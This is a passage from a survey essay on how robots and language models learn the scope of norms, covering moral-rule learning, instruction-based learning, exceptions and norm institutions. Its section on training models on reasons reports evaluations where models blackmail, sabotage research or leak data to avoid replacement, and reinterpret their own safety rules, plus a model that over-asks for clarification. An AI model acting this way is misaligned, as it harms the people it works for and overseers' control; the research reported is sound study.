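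The calculation fails if the rebukes depend on what the robot touches. A robot whose job is to collect mugs will be rebuked only about mugs, whichever rule is true. Both rules predict a rebuke every time it picks up one of Casey's mugs, so no number of these rebukes favours either rule. The robot would learn more by reaching for Casey's plate, because the two rules predict different outcomes there.

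The assumption that examples are drawn at random can also fail because a teacher chooses them deliberately. In the experiment in *Showing versus Doing* (2016), some people moved across a grid of coloured tiles just to do a task, while others did it to show someone else how. The people showing the task visited a wider variety of coloured tiles and went back to places they had already visited 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 times for the others. Someone who wanted to teach the robot to leave all of Casey's belongings alone would probably point to a coat or a plate as well as a mug, so three mugs chosen by a teacher would be even stronger evidence for the narrow rule. To judge how strong the evidence is, the robot has to know whether Casey was teaching it or just protecting a cup of coffee.

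### How people choose the scope of a rule

In *Rational Learners and Moral Rules* (2016), Nichols, Kumar and colleagues proposed that people use the size principle when they learn moral rules. According to *Learning social rules* (2016), a blog post about the study, participants who saw examples of actions that caused bad outcomes extended the rule to other such actions, but not to cases where someone failed to prevent a bad outcome. A robot that learned this way from rebukes for breaking plates would stop breaking them, but might not catch one sliding off the counter.

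Ayars and Nichols (2017), in *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules*, note that a single example was enough to produce this narrow reading. The size principle is weakest with one example, so something else may contribute. They suggest that people have learned that most rules concern what one does, not what one allows to happen, and expect new rules to be similar. An innate bias is another possibility.

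*Rational learners and parochial norms* (Partington, Nichols and Kushnir, 2023) reports the clearest test of the size principle for norms. Its 480 adult participants saw an island with about 100 inhabitants from two invented groups, the Hibbles and the Glerks. A video picked out four members of one group who were wearing, for example, a ribbon, and described each as breaking a rule. Participants then judged whether a member of the other group with a ribbon was also breaking the rule. The table compares how often they said yes with the predictions of a model that uses the size principle and gives equal prior probability to a rule for one group and a rule for both.

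| Share of islanders in the rebuked group | People who applied the rule to the other group | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 28% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 39% | 6% |
| 80% | 48% | 29% |

People read the rule more narrowly when the rebuked group was smaller, as the principle predicts, but they applied it much more widely than the model did. Among 120 children, the five- and six-year-olds applied it more widely still, extending it to the other group 66% of the time when the rebuked group made up only 20% of the islanders.

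Partington and colleagues attribute the gap to an expectation that rules apply to everyone. But no single expectation of this kind fits all three rows. The model would need starting odds of about 240 to 1 in favour of the wider rule to match the answers for the 20% group, but only about 2 to 1 for the 80% group. Perhaps people don't treat four violations in one short video as four independent draws. In any case, a robot that used odds like 125 to 1 without adjustment would probably interpret rules much more narrowly than the people teaching it.

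The form of a lesson also affects what people assume about actions that no rule mentions. In the experiments in *Unspoken Rules* (2018), people who had learned prohibitions inferred that everything else was allowed, while people who had learned permissions inferred that everything else was forbidden. People who had learned one rule of each kind tended to infer that the rest was allowed, though less so if an action might cause harm. These results support Tan and colleagues' default for a robot that people teach mainly by telling it what not to do, but not for one that receives a list of what it may do.

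### Showing and telling

A teacher can also influence the scope of a lesson by choosing whether to show it or describe it. *Show or Tell?* (Sumers, Ho and Griffiths, 2020) compared the two in a game where a learner had eight seconds to collect valuable objects and avoid bad ones. An object's value depended on its colour and shape. For example, pink circles might be worth the most, while pink squares might lose points. After each of ten rounds, the teacher either sent a message or replayed the round while the learner watched. Some teachers saw the colours and shapes, while others saw only what each object was worth.

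| | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Telling, teacher sees colours and shapes | 100 |
| Telling, teacher sees only values | 59 |
| Showing, teacher sees colours and shapes | 98 |
| Showing, teacher sees only values | 105 |
| No teacher | 59 |

When the teacher couldn't see the relevant features, telling was no better than having no teacher. These teachers resorted to messages such as "top left corner is the best", which didn't help in the next round. Showing worked whether or not the teacher could see the features, because the learner could see the colours and shapes and work out the pattern.

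But learners who watched demonstrations tended to pick up a simpler rule, favouring circles in general. Only learners whose teacher could describe the objects gave pink circles the right extra value. *Show or tell?* (Sumers, Ho and colleagues, 2023), a larger study, varied how complicated the rule was. Telling and showing both worked for rules about one feature, such as "triangles are good". As the rules became more complicated, telling worked much better than showing, as long as the teacher could name the features. Participants who taught a moderately complicated rule by demonstration found the task easy, but their learners found it hard.

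Many norms resemble the complicated rules in this study. "Leave Casey's things alone unless they're in the sink" combines an owner, a place and an exception, so a robot that only watched people might well learn a simpler rule. Telling the robot the rule would probably work better if it can perceive owners and sinks, just as the learners in the game could always see colours and shapes.

### Combining a sentence with a demonstration

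Since a sentence can identify the relevant features and a demonstration can show how to treat them, several recent systems use both. In an example from *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek et al., 2025), a person guides a robot arm carrying a mug along a curve around a laptop. The robot can't tell whether the person wants it to avoid the laptop, stay close to someone nearby, or just move in a curve until the person says, "Stay away from the laptop."

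Their robot describes each state with 19 numbers, including the positions of its gripper, the laptop, the table and the person. A language model reads the instruction and marks each number $j$ as relevant ($m_j = 1$) or irrelevant ($m_j = 0$). While the robot learns a reward function $r$ from the demonstrations, it incurs a penalty of

$$\sum_j (1-m_j)\,\big|\,r(s^{(j)} \mid \ell) - r(s \mid \ell)\,\big| ,$$

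where $\ell$ is the instruction and $s^{(j)}$ is the state $s$ with a random change to number $j$. The reward therefore shouldn't change when only irrelevant things do. If the instruction is about the laptop, moving the person should make no difference.

This method needed up to 4.7 times fewer demonstrations than one that used the sentence without marking what was relevant. Deleting the numbers marked irrelevant worked badly when the language model chose them, because the robot could not recover from a wrong deletion. With a penalty instead, strong evidence in the demonstrations can outweigh the language model's mistake.

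Hwang and colleagues also used demonstrations to clarify vague instructions. If a person says only "Stay away", a language model compares the demonstrated path with the shortest one and infers what the person was avoiding. Its suggestions included the right instruction 76.4% of the time. That test covered only six preferences, each about one of three objects, and a norm with several conditions would be harder to infer.

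In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), the robot says which feature it is unsure about. The paper's model of demonstrations gives each feature $i$ an importance $\theta_i$ and a level of attention $\beta_i$, and only the product $\beta_i\theta_i$ affects what the person does. If people's distance from a laptop varies widely across demonstrations, they may not care about that distance, or they may care but have been concentrating on keeping the cup upright. More demonstrations of the same kind can't distinguish between these explanations.

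The robot looks for features that vary more across the demonstrations than they would if people were controlling those features. It then says something like "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop" and asks for new demonstrations that take this feature into account. In simulation and with a real robot arm, these requests produced more accurate reward functions than random questions or further demonstrations without guidance.

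This approach could still miss a gap in the scope of a norm. If every demonstration took place at lunchtime, the robot might treat the time of day as something people had carefully controlled. It would then have no reason to check whether the norm also holds in the evening.

All these methods help a robot identify which features matter, but it may also have to widen a rule. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* describes a system that widens stated rules, which Tan and colleagues' robot never does. After a person says "Don't spill on my laptop", a language model adds the laptop to the features the robot takes into account, infers a likely purpose for the correction, and extends the feature to other electronic devices. It also removes features that no longer seem relevant.

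In simulated navigation tasks that required only widening, the system scored 0.91, where 0 is the worst possible route and 1 is the best. A method that could only add features scored 0.59, and a language model that rewrote the whole list at once scored 0.72. Twelve people who corrected a simulated robot arm also rated the system better at understanding their intentions than two alternatives, one that could only add features and one that could only remove them.

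Whether a robot should widen a rule depends partly on what the rule is about. Most people who protect a laptop from coffee would also protect a phone, so a language model can guess the wider rule from common sense. According to the study, this fails for personal or counterintuitive preferences. If Casey puts one mug off limits because it was a present, the model might extend the ban to every mug in the kitchen. The robot would then need a few of the verdicts that Tan and colleagues' system relies on to narrow the rule again.

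## Using the reason for a rule to apply it in new situations

If Casey says, "Leave that mug alone, it was a present," the robot has grounds to leave Casey's other presents alone too, but not to avoid every mug in the kitchen. A reason can both extend and limit a rule, but to use it, the robot has to know enough about the world to work out how the reason supports the rule.

### Keeping only the features an explanation needs

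The oldest method for this is explanation-based learning. Most learners compare many examples to find out which features matter, but this method can work from one. The learner uses what it already knows to prove that an action leads to a goal, then keeps only the features that the proof relied on. Huffman and Laird built the method into Instructo-Soar (1995), a simulated robot that takes English instructions in a room with tables, blocks, buttons, a light and an electromagnet.

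Holding an office door open illustrates what a robot has to learn to apply an instruction in new situations. Someone tells the robot to block the door open. It asks how, and the person tells it to pick up a red block and drop it next to the door. A robot that memorised this instruction would look for a red block whenever it had to hold a door open. But the colour doesn't matter, and the object doesn't have to be a block. It works because it is heavy enough for friction with the floor to hold the door.

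The robot can find this out in four steps:

1. It imagines the situation that the instruction applies to, with the door and the red block in it.
2. It imagines carrying out the instruction and the steps that follow, using what it knows about the effects of each action.
3. If the imagined sequence reaches the goal, that sequence is its proof that the instruction works.
4. It traces which facts the proof used, and stores a rule with only those facts as conditions.

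If an object needs to weigh more than five pounds to hold the door, the rule is

$$\text{goal: door held open},\quad \text{canPickUp}(x),\quad \text{weight}(x) > 5\ \text{lb} \;\Rightarrow\; \text{pick up } x .$$

The rule implied by the reason is wider than the instruction in one way, since a heavy green box would do, and narrower in another, since a light red block would not. To learn this from examples alone, a robot would need to see some light red blocks fail and some heavy objects other than red blocks succeed.

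The door example is only an illustration, but Huffman and Laird report similar results from Instructo-Soar itself. An instructor taught it to pick up a red block, starting with "Move to the yellow table." From this instruction it learned to move to whichever table the object was on, if the object was small and the gripper was open. It could then pick up a green block without further teaching.

The method would also help with the dishwasher and the job interview. Suppose Casey says, "Don't run the dishwasher, there's an interview next door." A robot that knows that dishwashers are noisy, that the wall is thin and that noise disturbs interviews can prove that running the machine would do harm. The proof depends on the noise and the interview, but not on the time of day or what the machine is for. So the robot may run the dishwasher at six, after the interview. It should also leave the coffee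 grinder off at two, during the interview, although Casey never mentioned the grinder.

### What a reason adds to a ban

Bans work slightly differently, because the robot has to prove that an action leads to something bad. In one of Huffman and Laird's sample dialogues, the instructor says, "Never grasp red blocks." The robot simulates grasping one and finds no bad result, so it asks, "Why not?" The instructor answers, "Red blocks are explosive."

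The robot already believes that touching an explosive object may set it off, so the answer supplies the one fact missing from its proof. The robot now stores both the fact that red blocks are explosive and a ban on grasping any explosive object, whatever its colour.

Huffman and Laird illustrate the consequences with green blocks instead of red ones. If the instructor later says that blue blocks are explosive, the robot will avoid those too, without a new ban. If the instructor had answered "Trust me" instead, the robot would have concluded only that it should avoid holding green blocks.

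Knowing the reason also lets the robot apply the lesson to other actions. An instructor can lead the robot step by step into closing its gripper around an explosive block without using the word "grasp". Once the gripper has closed, the robot recognises that it is in a bad state, opens the gripper, and learns not to close it around explosive objects. With a real explosive, recognising the problem only after the gripper has closed could be too late. Huffman and Laird accepted this delay because working out in advance every action that could lead to a bad state would take far too long.

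The reason for a ban should also limit what it covers. If someone has made one of the red blocks safe, there is no reason to ban that block. Instructo-Soar can use a reason to extend a ban to new objects, but it can't learn a later exception, because it can't revise anything it has already accepted. Huffman and Laird give the example of an instructor who forbids red blocks and later says that the ones with safety signs are fine.

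### When the explanation is missing or wrong

Often the robot doesn't know enough to complete a proof. What Instructo-Soar does then depends on what kind of instruction it has received:

| Situation | Response |
|---|---|
| It is learning a new procedure and hasn't heard the remaining steps | It memorises the step as given and explains it after the procedure is complete |
| The instructor has named the purpose of a single action ("To turn on the light, push the red button") | It guesses the missing fact, here that the button turns on the light, and asks the instructor to confirm it |
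| It already knows all the steps of a procedure but can't tell which one it has misunderstood | It gives up on explaining and guesses the rule's conditions from rough heuristics |
| None of these applies | It asks the instructor for more information |

The guesses can easily have the wrong scope. After the instruction about the light, the robot proposed that pushing a button turns on a light if both are on the same table. The instructor had to add that the button must be red. In another test, Huffman and Laird removed some of the robot's knowledge, including the fact that closing the hand around a block means holding it. The robot could no longer explain how to pick things up, and the rule it guessed was too narrow because it applied only to blocks, but also too broad because it applied to blocks of any size, including ones too big to grip.

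A false belief is more dangerous than a gap in a robot's knowledge. A gap leaves the robot's proof incomplete, which the robot can detect, but a false belief can complete the proof. Suppose the kitchen robot wrongly believes that the dishwasher is likely to overload the circuit and cut the power to the interview room. It can then "explain" Casey's request, but reasoning correctly from that belief will lead it to make two mistakes. It will refuse to boil the kettle, which uses a lot of power, and it will run the coffee grinder, which uses little.

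Instructo-Soar asks its instructor to confirm its guesses before it stores them, which catches some errors of this kind but not errors in the knowledge the robot already had. Long proofs are riskier than short ones, since small errors about each action can add up until the predicted outcome is very different from the real one. Usually the proof then fails, but occasionally it succeeds when it shouldn't. Huffman and Laird mention a later version that corrects a rule when an action doesn't have the expected result. That works for picking up blocks, where failure is obvious, but if the grinder disturbs an interview, the robot won't learn of its mistake unless somebody complains.

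### How people judge exceptions

In *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2022) measured which exceptions people accept to the rule against jumping a queue. They recruited 407 people online and kept the answers of the 301 who passed an attention check. Each participant read about people who wanted to skip a queue at a deli, a bathroom or an airport, in 25 scenarios altogether, and said whether it was acceptable. Participants also rated how much better or worse off skipping would leave the person doing it and the people waiting, and what would happen if everyone in that situation did the same.

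The share of people who accepted cutting in line varied gradually from case to case. If people had followed the plain rule "don't cut in line", they would have rejected every case. If they had followed a rule with one clear exception, such as "you may skip the queue if you don't want what the others are queueing for", nearly everyone would have agreed on each case. Of all the ratings, the one about everyone doing the same was most closely related to the verdicts.

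Awad and colleagues think this suggests that people ask themselves, "What if everyone did this?" The question makes sense for a robot at a shop counter because customers who see one person skip the queue may expect the same treatment (Arnold and Scheutz, 2023). But the correlation doesn't show that people reach their verdicts by asking this question. They may decide first and then rate the consequences to match. Awad and colleagues varied whether people gave their ratings before or after their verdicts, and found that the order didn't affect the verdicts in any scenario. They suggest that people had already considered the consequences when they gave their verdicts, but the result would be the same if people based their ratings on their verdicts.

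In *When to Make Exceptions*, Jin, Levine and colleagues (2022) invented a rule to test whether people can find exceptions to rules they have never seen before. A summer camp bans "cannonballing", or jumping into the pool curled up to make a big splash. Some participants read that the ban protected children's artwork from the water, others that it protected an art class from the noise. Jin and colleagues combined 28 cases about this rule with 66 about queues and 54 about damaging a neighbour's property. The table gives some examples.

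| Case | Said it was OK |
|---|---|
| Skipping a queue because one's flight leaves in three hours | 5% |
| Skipping a queue because one is diabetic and urgently needs sugar | 88% |
| Breaking all of a neighbour's windows for $100 | 3% |
| Painting over a neighbour's mural because a stranger will otherwise kill one's son | 87% |
| Cannonballing quietly but with a big splash, when the ban protects artwork from water | 32% |
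| Cannonballing to escape a bee, when the ban protects a class from noise | 70% |

If the ban were about noise, the quiet child in the fifth case would do no harm, so a robot would need to know the reason for the ban to judge that case. The other cases show that knowing a rule's purpose isn't enough. The child escaping a bee may well disturb the class, and the mural's owner loses the mural, but people accept these breaches because something more important is at stake. A robot that checked only whether a breach defeated the rule's purpose would not allow the child to escape the bee this way. All participants lived in the United States, and people elsewhere may judge such breaches differently, particularly in queues.

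Jin and colleagues also tested language models on the 148 cases. InstructGPT, one of the strongest models of the time, agreed with the majority of people in 64% of them, barely above the 61% it would have got by always answering "no". In 98.5% of its mistakes, it applied the rule where most people would have made an exception. For example, it answered that cannonballing was not allowed even when there was no art class to disturb. The researchers then prompted it to consider the rule's purpose and the costs and benefits of a breach before answering. This raised agreement only to 66%, though the mistakes became more balanced, with 67% now coming from applying the rule too strictly. The model did worst on the question about the rule's purpose, where its answers were not clearly better than random guesses.

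Those results are four years old and are weak evidence about current models. The robots in LUDIUS followed a family's rules in most episodes, even when the experimenters reversed the rules. But LUDIUS mostly tests whether a model follows a rule that clearly applies, and a model could do that well and still give different answers than people do about who may skip a queue.

### The case for firm rules

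A robot that may set a rule aside whenever the rule's purpose seems not to apply could justify breaking almost any rule. For example, a robot that wants to clear a table with a red block on it might reason that the block has been there for months without exploding, that its own grip is gentle, and that the ban was surely meant for clumsier robots. Each of these reasons sounds reasonable, so the robot picks up the block despite the ban.

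Arnold and Scheutz note that during the COVID pandemic people found reasons for not following the regulations, both before and after breaking them. They expect visitors to give many of the same reasons to a robot enforcing such rules in a hospital. A visitor who knew how the robot reasoned could supply the premises it needed to make an exception.

Hart and Fuller's debate about a rule banning vehicles from a park was partly about whether to follow a rule's words or its purpose. Schauer's answer was that a legal system can choose how strictly to follow the words. Applied to robots, this suggests that the right choice depends on how reliable the robot's judgement is. Suppose the words of a rule cover 100 cases, and breaking it would be right in 5 of them. A robot that always obeys makes 5 mistakes, while one that judges each case for itself and is right 90% of the time makes 10. The second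 robot would have to be right more than 95% of the time to do better than the first.

The costs of the two kinds of mistake may also differ. Let $p$ be the share of cases that are real exceptions and $e$ the robot's error rate, which for simplicity is the same in every case. Let $c_o$ be the cost of obeying when it should have broken the rule, and $c_b$ the cost of breaking the rule when it should have obeyed. Judging case by case is better only if

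$$e\,\big[\,p\,c_o + (1-p)\,c_b\,\big] \;<\; p\,c_o .$$

If wrongly breaking the rule is ten times as bad as wrongly obeying it, and $p$ is still 5%, the robot's error rate has to be below about 0.5%. With explosives, wrongly breaking the rule is presumably much more than ten times as bad.

This calculation supports firm rules where exceptions are rare and a wrongful breach is serious, and judgement where exceptions are common and mistakes do little harm, as in a queue. Firm rules can also harm people. Arnold and Scheutz describe a delivery robot in Pittsburgh that stopped in the dip in the kerb at a crossing and blocked a person in a wheelchair trying to get off the road. Waiting for the light is a sensible rule, but the robot should not wait in the only place where a wheelchair can leave the street.

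One reply to the objection is that a robot doesn't have to treat all its rules alike. It can hold firm on "never hand out medicine without a nurse's approval" and allow exceptions to "wait behind the line." It can also use the reason for a ban to extend it to new cases on its own, but ask a person before using that reason to make an exception. Such a robot would avoid blue explosive blocks without being told, and would ask before touching a red one with a safety sign. It would sometimes be overcautious, and it would need somebody to ask, but a visitor could not talk it into breaking a rule.

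Arnold and Scheutz reply differently to the worry about manipulation. They argue that people can exploit a robot without norms just as easily, and that others can at least inspect and criticise norms the robot states openly. This is a good argument for giving robots norms, but it doesn't answer someone who wants those norms to be firm.

Companies that build large language models face the same choice and describe their positions in public documents. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the Model Spec, which sets out how OpenAI's models should behave, as a combination of background values and explicit rules. OpenAI has changed the Spec substantially since the first version in 2024, and revises parts of it as it learns from how its models behave in use. OpenAI argues that people need clearer expectations as AI systems become more capable, and that writing these expectations down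 gives people something concrete to examine and question. Arnold and Scheutz make much the same case for norms that a robot states openly.

Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models puts more weight on explanation. Part of the reasoning, according to *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026), is that a model that understands why a rule exists can work out what to do in situations the rule doesn't mention. The opposing view is that values are too vague to constrain a model in unfamiliar situations, and that more detailed rules would work better.

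### Training language models on reasons

Several experiments in 2026 tested these views on language models that converse or handle office tasks. The experiments did not use robots, but many robots now run on similar models.

In the simplest experiment, Li, Wichers and colleagues trained two copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, on different sets of generated documents explaining an assistant's preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. One set explained them by a liking for affordable things, the other by a liking for American things. Both copies then trained on the same conversations, in which the assistant expressed those preferences. Afterwards, the first copy favoured cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, and the second took more pro-American positions on politics and culture.

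The demonstrations were identical, so the difference must have come from the documents. As in the wet corridor, where the same detours fitted two different bans, the demonstrations fitted more than one rule. The stated reason determined which rule the models applied, even on topics the conversations never touched. The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why* adds that the documents have to present the behaviour as a consequence of the value, not just mention both.

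Li, Wichers and colleagues then tested more serious behaviour. A model working as a company's email agent discovers that the company may replace it. It can prevent this by doing something harmful, such as leaking confidential data or putting an employee in danger. The training conversations were short chats without any such temptation. The models also trained on documents that explained, among other things, why fear of being shut down can distort judgement.

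Training on both the documents and the example conversations cut the rate of harmful behaviour from 68% to 5% in one model (Qwen2.5-32B) and from 54% to 7% in another (Qwen3-32B). Training on example conversations with written-out reasoning, but without the documents, left the rates at 48% and 14%. The documents alone also did much less than the combination. The advantage of including the documents shrank as the researchers added more example conversations, and with the largest sets, of up to 80,000, Qwen3-32B did about as well without the documents. The test had an unfamiliar form, but its subject was self-preservation, which the documents had discussed.

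A further experiment compared three documents that shared the same five rules. The first gave only the rules. The second added the reasons for each rule. The third instead split each rule into many more detailed ones, until it was as long as the second. Both additions reduced harmful behaviour. They also reduced something close to the self-serving reasoning that critics of flexible rules fear, where a model reinterprets its own safety rules to justify doing harm:

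| Trained on | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 20% | 6% |
| Rules and more detailed rules | 12% | 2% |
| Rules and reasons | 2% | 0% |

So the models that knew only the rules argued their way around them most often, which counts against the idea that firm rules are safer simply because they come without reasons. A model can twist a rule's words as well as its purpose. But the explanations also gave reasons for *following* the rules, and explanations that only stated a rule's purpose might not have worked as well.

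In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) compared training Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 on good actions with training it on good reasons. They tested the model in situations that tempted it to commit blackmail, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Before the extra training, it misbehaved 22% of the time.

The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 examples in which an assistant faced a similar temptation and didn't give in. Although the examples closely resembled the tests, misbehaviour fell only to 15%. They then generated new responses to the same kind of situation, in which the assistant also discussed its values and obligations. Training on these reduced the rate to about 3%. The assistant resisted the temptation in both sets, so most of the improvement came from what it said about its choice.

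In the next set of examples, which was quite different from the tests, a user faced the dilemma and asked the assistant for advice. This set was about one twenty-eighth the size of the largest set of temptation examples but worked as well, reducing misbehaviour to about 1%. To improve the examples, the researchers had Claude rewrite each answer to fit the relevant part of the constitution. Without that step, the rate was 19%. In a separate experiment, documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AI together cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%.

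Kutasov and colleagues also found that the model had learned some lessons too narrowly. Training directly on temptations like those in the tests improved the test results but not the model's behaviour in a broader check. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a later model that had received such training, almost never resorted to blackmail but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. In one of the tests, the original Sonnet 4 also behaved much better when the AI in the scenario was called Claude than when it had another name, although a norm should apply whatever the robot is called.

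Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* describes a similar but more difficult attempt with Gemini 3 Flash. Example conversations improved the model's behaviour in all four safety tests, which differed considerably from the training. Explanatory documents helped in most of the tests, but only after many weeks of failed attempts, some of which badly damaged the model's other abilities. Early versions of the model could list the values they had been trained on but didn't reliably act on them.

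To teach a model to ask for clarification when a request was unclear, a Google DeepMind team generated examples in which it did so. Each example was sensible, but the model learned the lesson too broadly and asked for clarification all the time, even when the question was "What is 1+1?" It had seen too few examples where it shouldn't ask. The team had the most success with a document that also explained how to weigh the desired traits against each other and when not to follow them, but the team didn't test whether these explanations made the difference.

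Even when training on documents works, the effect may not last. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) reports that a model trained on documents about concern for animals scored 77%, against 40% for one trained on example conversations. This advantage disappeared after 5,000 samples of unrelated training. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* found that the effects of training on documents about well-behaved or badly behaved AI tended to vanish once the model learned to reason at length. The effects also didn't carry over to realistic conversations and tasks.

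Kutasov and colleagues, by contrast, found that the benefits of their documents survived later reinforcement learning, and even grew. This may be because their later training rewarded the model for avoiding harm, which pushed it in the same direction as the documents, whereas the later training in the other two studies was on something else. The documents also differed, and OpenAI leaves open that other kinds might have a more lasting effect.

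A household robot's maker would probably keep training it on unrelated tasks, such as opening new kinds of jar or loading new kinds of dishwasher. This training could weaken the robot's reasons for leaving Casey's mug alone. Storing "it was a present" in words next to the rule would be safer, because an update couldn't erase it and Casey could correct it if the robot had misunderstood.

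## Carrying norms to new settings through abstract roles and categories

A robot can also carry a norm to a new setting if the norm doesn't depend on details of the old one. For example, "A buyer pays for the goods before leaving with them" holds in most shops, while "Take the batteries to the cash register by the door" is useful in only one. To apply the general norm, the robot has to know who the buyer is, which objects are the goods and how to pay. When it moves to another shop, it can keep the norm and change only what the terms refer to.

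### Institutions and their grounding

Tomic, Pecora and Saffiotti (2018), in *Norms, Institutions, and Robots*, define an *institution* as a set of roles, actions and artifacts (objects), together with the norms that refer to them. A norm combines a qualifier such as "must" or "before" with one or more triples, each containing a role, an action, and an object or second role. For example, must(buyer, pay, seller) means that buyers must pay sellers.

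None of these terms refers to anyone or anything in particular. A separate description, the *domain*, lists the actual agents, the things they can do and the objects around them. A *grounding* links the institution's terms to items in the domain. Children playing football in a meadow, for example, might link "goal posts" to two trees, "football field" to the meadow and "goalkeeper" to a child called Tom. Robots can play by the same norms with a different grounding, and a robot without legs can link "kick" to pushing the ball. The philosopher John Searle described such links in the form "X counts as Y in context C", as when a piece of paper counts as money.

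The grounding also gives each norm a precise meaning. If $A_{\text{role}}$ is the set of agents linked to a role and $B_{\text{act}}$ the set of behaviours linked to an action, the agents fulfil a "must" norm when

$$\forall a \in A_{\text{role}}\;\; \exists\, b \in B_{\text{act}},\, t : \quad a \text{ is doing } b \text{ at time } t .$$

Every agent in the role must therefore perform the action at least once. Under must(buyer, pay, seller), a buyer who leaves the shop without buying anything has neglected a duty, so a robot should take on the role only when it has something to buy.

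Tomic and colleagues call a grounding *admissible* if each agent with a duty can carry it out with the linked objects, and each role has the right number of agents, such as one goalkeeper per team. These conditions would rule out a goalkeeper that can't block a ball, but they don't cover the norm's purpose.

### Learning a policy for buyers and goods

Tomic, Pecora and Saffiotti (2019), in *Robby is Not a Robber (anymore)*, used an institution to train Robby, a simulated robot, by reinforcement learning. Robby had to buy a pack of batteries under three norms: take the goods, pay at the place for paying, and take the goods before paying. At any moment, each norm is fulfilled, violated or neither. For example, Robby violates the third norm if it pays before picking anything up.

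A program turns these states into rewards, so nobody has to design a reward function for each norm by hand. In the simplest version, Robby earns 1 point once it has fulfilled every norm and loses a tiny amount for each step. This is hard to learn from because Robby has to complete the whole sequence by chance before it earns anything.

A second version also rewards each norm as Robby fulfils it, but stops all rewards after a violation. Tomic and colleagues tried this on a longer task with five norms, where Robby also had to leave through the door after paying. Each norm was worth 0.2 points. If Robby takes the batteries and walks straight out, it gets only the 0.2 points for taking them, because leaving before paying violates a norm. If it pays before leaving, it gets almost 2 points, 1 for the separate norms and 1 for fulfilling them all.

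A policy trained this way would still work only for batteries. If someone linked "goods" to a drill instead, Robby wouldn't switch to fetching the drill. Tomic and colleagues therefore also trained an *abstract policy*, which represents the shop in the institution's terms. The ordinary policy has 162 inputs, including the kind of object each of seven distance sensors has detected, while the abstract policy has 39. Its sensors identify the goods and the place for paying, and register everything else only as an object.

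In a shop with 3 items, Robby learned to buy the batteries even with the simplest rewards. With 13 items, the ordinary policy succeeded in only one of ten training runs, while the abstract policy succeeded in almost all. Part of this advantage comes from the grounding, which identifies the relevant objects for the abstract learner, while the ordinary learner has to discover them. On the longer task, rewarding each norm separately helped the ordinary policy a lot, but some runs still hadn't finished learning after 4 million steps. Combining those rewards with the abstract policy worked best. In a final experiment, a buyer and a seller trained together and learned to pay and accept payment at the same moment.

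The abstract policy also transferred. When Tomic and colleagues linked "goods" to the drill, Robby found the drill, picked it up and paid for it without any further training.

They then moved the policy to a factory yard, where a robot called Forky had to lift boxes off a conveyor belt and take them to a container's hatch for disposal. They linked "buyer" to Forky, "goods" to a box, "get goods" to lifting and "pay" to leaving the box behind. Forky moved at half Robby's speed, the yard was bigger than the shop, and the boxes moved and were sometimes missing. Even so, Forky got the box to the hatch in most episodes. Another 200,000 steps of training in the yard did not improve the results, and a policy trained there from scratch had learned almost nothing after 4 million steps.

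The transfer is striking, but it carried over only a pattern of movement: find an object, pick it up, take it somewhere and do something with it there. Nobody in the yard is selling anything, and leaving a box at a hatch doesn't compensate anyone. This mismatch did no harm because the experimenters wanted the boxes moved and chose the links themselves. Tomic and colleagues write that a human engineer can decide whether a policy suits a domain, but that how a robot could choose the links itself is an open question.

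### Separating the context from the task

In Tomic and colleagues' system, people write the norms. *Designing Context-Sensitive Norm Inverse Reinforcement Learning Framework for Norm-Compliant Autonomous Agents* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2020) presents a method meant to let a robot learn norms from demonstrations, including when each norm applies. The method separates the state $s$, which concerns the robot's task, from the context $c$, which affects the norms but not the task. For a robot waiter, the state is its position and the context is which guests want a drink.

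The robot learns one reward function $R_k(s)$ for each norm, and an activation function $\phi_k(s,c)$, a neural network that estimates how much each norm matters at the moment. It can then act on the weighted sum

$$R(s,c) = \sum_{k} \phi_k(s,c)\, R_k(s), \qquad \sum_k \phi_k(s,c) = 1,$$

where one of the reward functions is for the task itself. It can also simply follow the reward function with the largest weight.

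The robot therefore needs one reward function per norm instead of one per context, which saves computation. Suppose five guests each either want a drink or don't, in a room with 15 × 15 = 225 positions. There are then 2⁵ = 32 contexts and 225 × 32 = 7,200 combinations of position and context. The computation in each round of planning grows with the square of the number of states. If the robot needs six reward functions, planning over all the combinations takes about 170 times as much computation as planning for each function over positions alone, since $7{,}200^2 / (6 \times 225^2) \approx 171$.

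In the first test, the waiter had to cross a room to the kitchen, serving guests who wanted something and keeping away from the rest. After training on 500 demonstrations, the waiter behaved much like the demonstrator. In a harder test, a supply car followed a marathon runner who was faster than the car. When tired, the runner stopped at a supply point for only four time steps. The car had to be at the supply point if the runner stopped and stay away if the runner was passing through.

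Guo and colleagues compared their method with three standard forms of inverse reinforcement learning. Their method's running time grew linearly with the number of guests or supply points, while the running time of the other three grew exponentially. With five supply points, only one of the three was fast enough to include in the comparison, and it was worse than their method at reaching the runner when needed.

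The method can, within limits, handle contexts absent from its data. Suppose no demonstration shows the first, third and fourth guests all wanting drinks at once. The activation function receives each guest's status and distance as separate inputs, so it still produces weights for this combination. If it has learned to put the nearest guest in need first, the weights will be right. Guo and colleagues don't report a test on combinations held out of the training data, so it isn't clear how reliably this works.

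The robot can only reweight norms it already has. If a guest has fainted, and the context records only who wants a drink, the robot will treat that guest like anyone else who doesn't want one. Moving the robot to a different house would be harder still, because the reward functions refer to the positions of particular guests.

The method also assumes that the robot's actions don't affect the context. That is odd for a waiter, since serving a guest a drink usually changes whether the guest wants one. The robot can react once a guest's status has changed, but it can't plan for the change. This limitation would matter more for a norm that takes effect when the robot breaks another norm, such as the duty to put up a note after moving Casey's mug.

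### Mapping new objects onto familiar ones

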